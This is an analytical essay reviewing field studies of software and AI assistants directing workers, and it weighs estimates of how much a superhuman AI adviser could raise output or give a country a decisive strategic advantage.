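| | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
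| Any tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes programs that draw up the weekly rota and programs that only record working hours. The survey therefore shows that firms commonly use software for some management tasks, but not how many people take instructions from it minute by minute.

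### A trip and a warehouse shelf

Ride-hailing drivers take instructions from software. Kellogg and colleagues review studies of how Uber's software worked in the 2010s. It offered a driver a passenger without showing the destination, so she had to accept or refuse before she could judge whether the trip would pay. During the drive it recorded how sharply she braked and accelerated, and could suggest that she rest. It often assigned her the next passenger before she had dropped off the first. If three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe, it urged her to go home.

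The driver still had to find the passenger in a crowd, steer through traffic and deal with a blocked street. Uber's software could direct a very large workforce partly because drivers already had the hardest skill, driving, when they signed up, so Uber did not have to teach it.

Warehouse software can take over more of the worker's thinking. Amazon stored goods on whichever shelves had room instead of keeping similar items together. The software recorded where everything was and directed each worker to the right place. Workers could not figure out an item's location themselves, so they could not find anything when the software broke down. An organization that relies on live direction can save on training, but it can no longer carry on when the connection fails.

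### Packers who chose a bigger box

Workers who know their job sometimes ignore the software. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, warehouse packers get instructions from software on which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions on 5.8 per cent of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

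The researchers give two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes a packer has information the software lacks. He may know, for example, that a coat folds smaller than its listed size. At other times he finds the prescribed arrangement too awkward to follow exactly, or doesn't want to follow it, and takes a larger box. Stricter supervision might reduce the second kind of departure, but it would also suppress the first.

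Sun and colleagues instead adjusted the instructions in advance for packages that, based on past records, they predicted packers would switch to a larger box. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old software or the new. Among the targeted packages, packers switched boxes for 23.8 per cent under the new software, compared with 29.5 per cent under the old, and average packing time was 4.5 per cent lower.

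The gain for a whole warehouse must have been smaller. If the rates describe the same warehouses, the targeted packages made up at most about a fifth of the total (5.8 / 29.5), because a larger share would alone have produced more departures than the researchers observed. If targeted packages also take about as long to pack as others, total packing time fell by less than 1 per cent. This is still worthwhile at Alibaba's scale, and Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

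A superhuman adviser could use the same method with much better predictions, provided somebody recorded what people did with its earlier instructions. A ministry that builds one dam has no such record, unlike Alibaba, which had an enormous number of packages to learn from.

### Merchants who kept slow sellers

Managers overrule software too. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a chain of car parts stores. The chain's software flagged parts that particular stores should stop stocking, but the merchants who managed the product range could keep them. For about 4,400 products, the chain followed the software's recommendations in a randomly chosen 15 per cent of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

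The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. A likely explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a new part, while a merchant may know that many cars of the right model will soon need it. For an old part, the sales record contains most of the information needed to predict demand. The chain might have made more profit by letting merchants overrule the software only on growing products.

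Overriding also becomes riskier as advice improves. Suppose software is wrong in five cases out of 100, and a manager overrules it in ten, including four of the five. He corrects four mistakes but makes six new ones, for a total of seven. If a better adviser is wrong only once in 100 and he still overrules it ten times, he makes nine mistakes even if he catches the one error. To be useful, he would have to be much more selective, for instance by overruling the adviser only when he knows a fact it hasn't been given.

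### Suggested replies in a call centre

In these experiments the software issued a decision and people either followed it or didn't. An AI model can instead help a worker during a conversation with a customer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. The questions were often complicated, and a typed chat lasted about 40 minutes.

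The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developers had trained the model further on customer-support chats with known outcomes, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best agents. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Only two people were available to teach agents to use it, so access spread gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and reached 1,636 of the 5,172 agents. This let the researchers compare agents who already had the assistant with those who got it later or never did.

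Agents with the assistant solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15 per cent rise from an average of 1.97. Their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, and they handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved hardly changed.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents also learned faster. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

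Managers chose who received the training first, and they may have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by using the date when the first member of each agent's team got access, and again found that agents worked faster. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, although the researchers had no record of its control group and instead compared the pilot agents with all the others. The average gain at this company is therefore fairly well established. GPT-3 is very old now, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

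### Why novices did better here than in Kenya

In the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, the weaker business owners did worse with it than without it. The call-centre agents had an easier task because their assistant could read the customer's own words, while a Kenyan owner had to describe the business and might leave out the profit margin. The call-centre assistant also based its suggestions on conversations with recorded results, and it made no suggestion when it had too little data on a subject.

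The agents could also act on suggestions more easily. An agent could send a good reply with almost no further work, but an owner who decided to sell a new dish had to buy ingredients, cook it and find customers. A bad reply might waste a few minutes of the agent's time, while a bad discount could cost the owner a month's profit. The agent could also see how the customer reacted and try something different in the next chat. The two studies can't show which of these differences mattered most, but together they make it plausible that people with little judgement of their own gain most from advice when it is specific, easy to follow and quick to test.

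Data on how often agents followed the suggestions support this, though not conclusively. On average, agents followed 38 per cent of them. Productivity rose by about 10 per cent among those who followed the fewest in their first month, and by close to 25 per cent among those who followed the most. But this difference may have arisen because agents who found the suggestions useful followed more of them.

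Agents kept some of the skill when the system failed. During occasional outages lasting minutes or hours, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had often ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that people can learn from live direction if they try out what it recommends, at least in jobs done with words, since a technician learning how firmly to tighten a clamp would get less from it.

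### A much smaller gain at Alibaba

A later trial at Alibaba shows how much the gain depends on the rest of the job. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 new customer-service agents, chosen at random. The agents handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries.

| | American software company | Alibaba |
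|---|---|---|
| Average chat before the assistant, or overall | About 40 minutes | Just under 8 minutes |
| When the assistant helped | Throughout the chat | Only in the opening stage |
| Use | Agents followed 38% of suggestions | Agents used it in about 22% of chats |
| Length of chats | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Whether problems were solved | Little change | No change in how many customers came back within three days |
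| Best fifth of agents | Slightly lower quality | Lower ratings and more customers coming back |

The Alibaba assistant diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Identifying the problem took an average of 35.5 seconds out of 466, so even instant diagnosis would have shortened the average chat by only 7.6 per cent, unless it also changed what happened later. Much of the remaining time went on getting sellers or internal systems to approve the solution, and the assistant could not give that approval.

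Low use also held down the average reduction in chat length. On average across agents' working days, agents used the assistant in 29 per cent of their chats. If it had no effect on the other chats, it shortened the chats where they used it by about 4 per cent (1.1 / 0.29), still well below the American figure.

Customers gave slightly better ratings on average, and the weaker agents improved most. The decline among the best agents was unexpected, because they used the assistant less and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted their routine. Agents usually had two or three chats open at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer. This explanation fits the records but is uncertain. If it is right, managers should let skilled workers choose whether to have live direction, and should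 check more than their speed.

### Resistance and harm

Workers don't always object to instructions from software. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in which workers believed that an algorithm had set their workload. Their productivity rose by an average of 17.9 per cent. Ni and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that software can raise productivity when workers think it assigns work fairly.

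Workers are less willing to follow an instruction when they can't see the reason for it and their pay depends on the result. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that used software to choose which customers its salespeople should approach. The salespeople earned commission and often thought the software had picked the wrong people, but they could not see what its choices were based on. So they pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them. Like the football cutters in Sialkot, they controlled what the employer could learn about the new method, because it could not judge a recommendation that the salesperson had never really tried to follow.

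Ride-hailing drivers have also learned to manipulate the software. In 2019, drivers at an airport near Washington told a local television station that they switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. When the software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, they switched the apps back on. A better system might detect the trick, but drivers would still have a reason to look for another.

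Software that sets the pace of work can harm workers physically. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded in 2024 that Amazon's demands for speed contributed to injuries in its warehouses, a conclusion Amazon disputed. In the OECD survey, 27 per cent of managers who used algorithmic tools said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The survey recorded managers' opinions, not injuries, but managers have little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

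People who are hurt or exhausted are likely to leave, and then the employer loses time as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 per cent of call-centre agents leave each year and that replacing one in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000. At those rates, a centre with 1,000 agents would spend $6 million to $12 million a year on replacements. If a faster pace raised turnover to 80 per cent, the centre would spend another $2 million to $4 million a year and have 200 more beginners to train. The AI assistant instead reduced turnover among newer agents, and customers were more polite to agents who had it. These results are encouraging for software that makes a difficult job easier, but they are little guide to the effects of software that makes people hurry.

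Laws limit some of these practices. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers companies that organize work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. It also gives workers a right to an explanation of important decisions. However quickly software could make such decisions, a government that wanted to use it to direct a large workforce would need people to review them and answer complaints.

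Resistance can also stop firms from adopting the tools. In every country the OECD surveyed except the United States, managers at firms without them most often cited cost as the reason, followed by staff resistance.

### Longer jobs and shared ones

Live direction by software has worked on a large scale where tasks are short, results are measurable, and one person's work hardly affects another's. The American call-centre study covered three million chats, most of them over within the hour, which gave the software plenty of evidence about which replies worked. A government that builds ten power stations gets only ten results and has to wait years for them. Agents at both companies also worked separately, so a suggestion to one did not disrupt anyone else's plans.

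Kellogg and colleagues mention systems that prompt a team to stop and vote on its next step, or that change the team's hierarchy and division of work as new information comes in. These examples show that software can reorganize a team, but they don't show how such a team would perform on a project lasting several years.

AI models have also begun to direct people in small experiments. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and asked people from Andon Labs to fill the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods below cost and gave discounts too readily. Later models are much more capable, so the loss is weak evidence about what AI could do now. The helpers were part of the experiment, so the experiment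 didn't test how reliably strangers would carry out a machine's requests. A system that can hire and pay people is also no longer an advice-only AI.

An assistant that helps the slowest workers most, as in the call centres, might help more on a joint project. Suppose that ten people each prepare one part of a design, and the next stage can't begin until all ten have finished. Nine of them need seven days and the slowest needs ten. An assistant that makes only the slowest person 36 per cent faster cuts the wait from ten days to 7.4.

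But unlike the chats, the parts of a joint project have to fit together. An AI that tells an electrician to move a cable has to find out whether the plasterers have already closed the wall and, if they haven't, tell them about the change before they do.

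## How much a superhuman adviser could speed up human work

Nobody has measured how much a superhuman adviser would add to the output of a whole economy, so the published figures are estimates. The most explicit is in *The industrial explosion*, where Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought suggest that AI direction could raise the physical output of human workers about tenfold without better robots. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise each of them in real time. It would also improve how whole factories run and adjust the plans of large projects as it tracked everyone's progress.

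In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains together. They warn that they are less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. They think AI direction could in principle spread quickly, but that the actual pace would depend on adaptability, regulation and other human factors.

| Source of the gain | Multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers compared with the average |
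| Better-run firms | About 3 | Top firms compared with the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | People leaving office work that AI can do |
| All three | About 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down |

### Better workers and better firms

The figure for workers rests mainly on two studies of people doing the same job. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of performance was 20 per cent of the average, so a worker three standard deviations above the average would produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. In the other study, such a worker would produce 1.9 times as much. On a normal curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good, so doubling output means bringing everyone slightly above that level.

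Some of the measured difference between workers is luck, such as an easy batch or a machine that ran well. If luck caused half the variance in the first study, the true standard deviation would be 14 per cent, and the best worker in 740 would produce 1.4 times the average. Part of the remaining difference comes from strength and years of practice, which advice can't quickly supply. By comparison, the call-centre assistant raised average output by 15 per cent.

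The estimate could also be too low. If performance doesn't follow a normal curve and a few workers are many times better than the rest, teaching everyone the best workers' methods would add more. An adviser might also find methods that no worker uses. The new die in Sialkot, for example, cut 9 per cent more pentagons from a sheet than a skilled cutter could get with the old one.

Davidson and Hadshar use the spread of firm productivity in three papers to estimate how much firms could gain. They find that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They stop at two standard deviations because AI could do little in the short run to improve things such as the quality of a firm's equipment.

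Among American plants that make uniform products such as block ice and white bread, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity is roughly twice as productive as one at the 10th. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal curve, a plant two standard deviations above the median is 1.7 times as productive as the median plant. The low end of the range therefore looks about right for simple, uniform products, and 3 looks too high.

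Advice can close only part of the productivity gap between firms, even when that gap is measured accurately. Suppose a top firm produces three times as much per worker as an average one, with better machines accounting for a factor of 1.5 and better staff for 1.3. Suppose also that its famous brand lets it charge 1.2 times as much, which statistics based on the value of sales count as higher productivity. Management then explains only the remaining factor of 1.28, since 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.28 is about 3. Using two standard deviations instead of three is a rough way to allow for this. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian mills, where consultants achieved a gain of 17 per cent. A superhuman adviser that never left would probably achieve more.

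### Multiplying the gains

Multiplying the three gains is correct only if each one keeps its full effect after the others have happened. Davidson and Hadshar avoid the most obvious double counting by comparing workers within a firm first and then comparing firms. But top firms also tend to hire better people. In the example above, better staff gave the top firm a factor of 1.3. If AI has already brought every worker to the level of the best, that part of the gap between firms has closed, and the combined gain from workers and firms falls from 6 to 4.6.

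Davidson and Hadshar expect many people to move to manual jobs once AI does their mental work, but no study supports the doubling from additional manual workers. If 35 of every 100 workers now do manual jobs, more than half of the other 65 would have to switch to double that number. An AI that only gave advice would free fewer people, because somebody would still have to send the letters it drafted and enter its figures in the accounts.

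The newcomers would also need machines. A factory that runs one shift a day could put the newcomers on a second shift and roughly double its output, but a factory that already runs day and night could not. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.6 if the amount of equipment stays the same, so doubling the workers multiplies output by about 1.5 (2^0.6).

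The table shows how much the total depends on these choices. The numbers in the last two columns are illustrations, not estimates from data.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Middle example | Cautious example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All three | 12 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Even the cautious total, in which output rises to 2.3 times its old level in five years, would mean extraordinary growth of about 18 per cent a year. A tenfold rise in the same time would require growth of 58 per cent a year, and the steelworks, power stations and mines that supply the factories would have to expand too. Davidson and Hadshar answer that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. That argument is good over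 decades but weaker over five years, since a new mine often takes more than ten years to open.

### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect any such speedup to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing AI methods faster does little to speed up the later stages of developing useful products, deciding to use them, and changing firms, laws and habits to make their use worthwhile.

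Safety is one reason organizations are slow to adopt more complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. A tool sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

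Organizations also slow the gains from a new technology, because they have to change how they work to benefit from it. Factories got little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners gained much only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

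This history supports both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that industries could work out the new methods only by experimenting, so factory owners spent part of the 40 years finding out what a good electric factory looked like. A superhuman adviser might have told them most of this at the start. They would still have had to rebuild their factories and retrain their workers, but a leader who had already accepted the advice could have begun decades earlier. The essay describes how a technology spreads through a whole society, where most people have no such adviser and many don't want to change.

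Its evidence on recent adoption is also open to different readings. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take the second figure as the better measure of adoption. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use then rose dramatically when ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. People were slow to change their habits, but the rise shows that a change can spread fast when nobody has to decide to make it. American cities likewise adopted new wording far more often when they could put it in a letter they already sent.

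Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI might improve itself until it was far more capable than people. In the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

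Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still apply if a superhuman adviser existed, because they attribute the delay to organizations. But they don't accept that an adviser could be superhuman in the usual sense, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument is therefore strongest against a sudden rise in an entire economy's output, and weaker against rapid progress by a government that puts all its effort into a few projects.

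### Turning car factories into robot factories

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a superintelligence that directs the conversion of existing factories to make robots, which help build more factories. It compares this with the Second World War, when governments converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of *AI 2027* with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that the superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a research laboratory, without the slow feedback from everyday use that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

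The Liberty shipyards are a useful comparison because ordinary firms and workers there had to change quickly. Their output per hour rose to about 2.7 times its starting level in three years. A leader who wanted more of one product could therefore hope for a larger gain than in the cautious example above, at least with new equipment and a design that suits beginners.

The Liberty ship is less useful as evidence for a new kind of machine, because it used familiar technology. A factory that makes robots would need motors, sensors and batteries from hundreds of suppliers, many of which would have to convert to making robot parts at the same time. If a robot needs 200 kinds of part and 199 are ready after six months, the factory can't deliver until the last one arrives. Wartime governments could also ration steel and stop firms from making cars for the public, while a government at peace might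 have to buy the factories or change the law.

An adviser could help most with the parts, by designing a robot around components that factories already mass-produce and by finding likely shortages before they stop a production line. The scenario soon stops being about advice, however, because the robots take over the work that people did.

### Simple tasks in complicated organizations

Many tasks are easy for anyone who has the right facts and permission. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker has a clear objective, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when the worker has to get these from other people.

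In one example, two companies merge and someone in HR has to work out the official starting date of a group of employees. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict or be confidential.

Suppose each of the five sources takes two days to consult, and resolving a conflict between them takes another two. An employee who consults the sources one after another needs 12 days. An AI that did the sum instantly would save her a few minutes, but if it told her at the start which sources she needed, she could consult all five at once and finish in four days, saving eight.

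Barres and colleagues list six conditions that make work organizationally difficult. The table applies them to an advice-only AI.

| Condition | What an adviser could supply | What other people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks depend on one another | An order of work with less waiting | The finished work |
| Information is scattered | Whom to ask, and which source to believe | Unwritten facts, and access to confidential ones |
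| Others hold the authority | A list of approvals and a draft of each request | The decision |
| Timing matters | A realistic schedule | Prompt answers |
| Interests conflict | A bargain that suits both sides | Their real terms, and their consent |
| Conditions change | A new plan within minutes | News of the change |

Some of the missing information is about what people want, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill. A superhuman AI could probably work out what resources a chair or table requires without asking a carpenter. It would have much more trouble learning how willing a particular person is to do a particular job at each rate of pay. The Sialkot cutters hid both kinds of information.

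Existing tests of AI give little idea of how well it would handle such conditions. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, and only 23 per cent included any of the six. Information was scattered or contradictory in 66 of the benchmarks, but colleagues held that information in only four of those. The researchers used an AI model to classify the papers describing the tests, so they may have missed conditions that a paper didn't mention. Coverage is improving, since a third of the tests published in 2026 included at least one condition.

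One customer-service test, which Barres helped create, puts AI models in a position close to an adviser's. The models did substantially worse when they had to guide a user through the steps than when they could act alone. The test dates from 2025, and newer models may do much better, but it shows that a model can be better at doing a task than at getting someone else to do it.

### How much output a decisive advantage would need

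A leader who can't speed up every organization might still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose his country produces a quarter of the world's output and other countries don't grow. It would have to triple its output to equal the rest of the world combined. Its share of world output would be 77 per cent under the tenfold estimate, 56 per cent under the middle example and 44 per cent under the cautious example. Whether advice alone could make one country outproduce all the others therefore depends on the least certain factors.

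A country might not have to outproduce all its rivals to dominate them militarily. The Forethought conversation considers whether having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough. An economy that grows by 2.3 per cent a year takes 30 years to double, but a country that doubles its output by making twice as many of today's trucks and shells doesn't have the weapons of 30 years from now. To get them, it would have to spend the extra output on research and then build the weapons it developed, while its rivals watched and responded.

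The conversation also considers whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage, since they might find it easier to move millions of people into factories or override local objections. But an adviser needs accurate reports, and officials who fear punishment have a reason to send false ones. A ruler who promotes loyal officers over competent ones, as al-Maliki did in Iraq, also weakens the organizations that have to carry out the plan.

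### Choosing the best organization

A leader with one important project can give the work to the best firm instead of trying to improve an average one. If the gap between top and average firms is anything like Davidson and Hadshar's range, this could save more time than any advice on how to do the work. An adviser could help him tell an excellent firm from a lucky one by looking at how each achieved its results.

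He can't then expect to triple the firm's productivity again. The threefold gain comes from making average firms as productive as the top ones, and this firm is already one of the top firms. Similarly, the most skilled call-centre agents solved no more problems with the assistant than without it.

The best organizations are also small compared with everything a leader might want done. If an industry had 100 firms with the same number of workers, and the best five produced three times as much per worker as the others, those five would make only 14 per cent of the industry's output. To make all of it, they would need about seven times as many workers, most of whom they would have to hire from the firms they were replacing.

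The best organization could provide a decisive strategic advantage by itself only if it could make something that mattered even in small numbers. An army also depends on its average battalions, which have to hold their part of the front however good the best ones are.

### Redesigning the organization

An adviser could instead tell the leader how to rebuild an organization. It might suggest merging two offices that spend most of their time negotiating with each other, or letting the official who has the facts make the decision. Such changes reduce what Barres and colleagues call the organizational difficulty of every later task, whereas a good plan reduces it for only one.

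Making a change can reduce output at first. Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a month, and a redesign halves its output for six months and then raises it to 150. The factory loses 300 machines during the change and needs another six months to make them up. After two years it has made 600 more machines than it would have without the redesign, a gain of 25 per cent. A leader facing a war or an election within the first year would do better not to redesign the factory.

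A leader could avoid the early loss by building a new organization beside the old one, as Eisenhower did when he gave the U-2 to the CIA. But the new organization would take experienced people away from the old one. It would also depend on existing ministries for permits, fuel or recruits unless the leader redesigned those ministries too.

A country seeking a decisive advantage would have to reorganize its army, its arms factories and much of its government while its rivals could still attack. Armies are vulnerable when officers have new commanders and units have just received unfamiliar equipment. The adviser could suggest changing one part at a time to reduce the danger, but that would give other countries more time to notice the preparations and copy them or form an alliance.

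### Choosing goals that need few people

A leader could also ask the adviser for a goal that hardly depends on large organizations. The U-2 program, for example, needed only 20 aircraft. A few scientists might carry out a decisive experiment, or a few negotiators might split a hostile alliance. Such a plan would need few handovers, the leader could choose the people himself, and the adviser could direct each of them.

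A superhuman adviser may speed up harmful work more than useful work. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. They think the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and they want governments to invest in defences throughout society. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two positions are compatible, because slow organizations delay the useful work of an economy far more than they delay a small group that wants to do damage.

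The time people need to carry out advice also delays defenders. A small team might find a weakness in a rival's computer network in a day, while the rival's ministries and power companies might take months to install the repair. If the rival had a superhuman adviser, it would know what to repair but would still need people to do it.

Damage alone would not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, because he would also have to prevent retaliation and stop his opponents from recovering. If a small team shut down a country's electricity, the country's engineers would start to restore it and its armed forces would still have their weapons. The leader would need many soldiers, police and administrators to disarm those forces and then govern the country. He could do without most of these people only if his opponents gave in because of what the small team had done or could do again.
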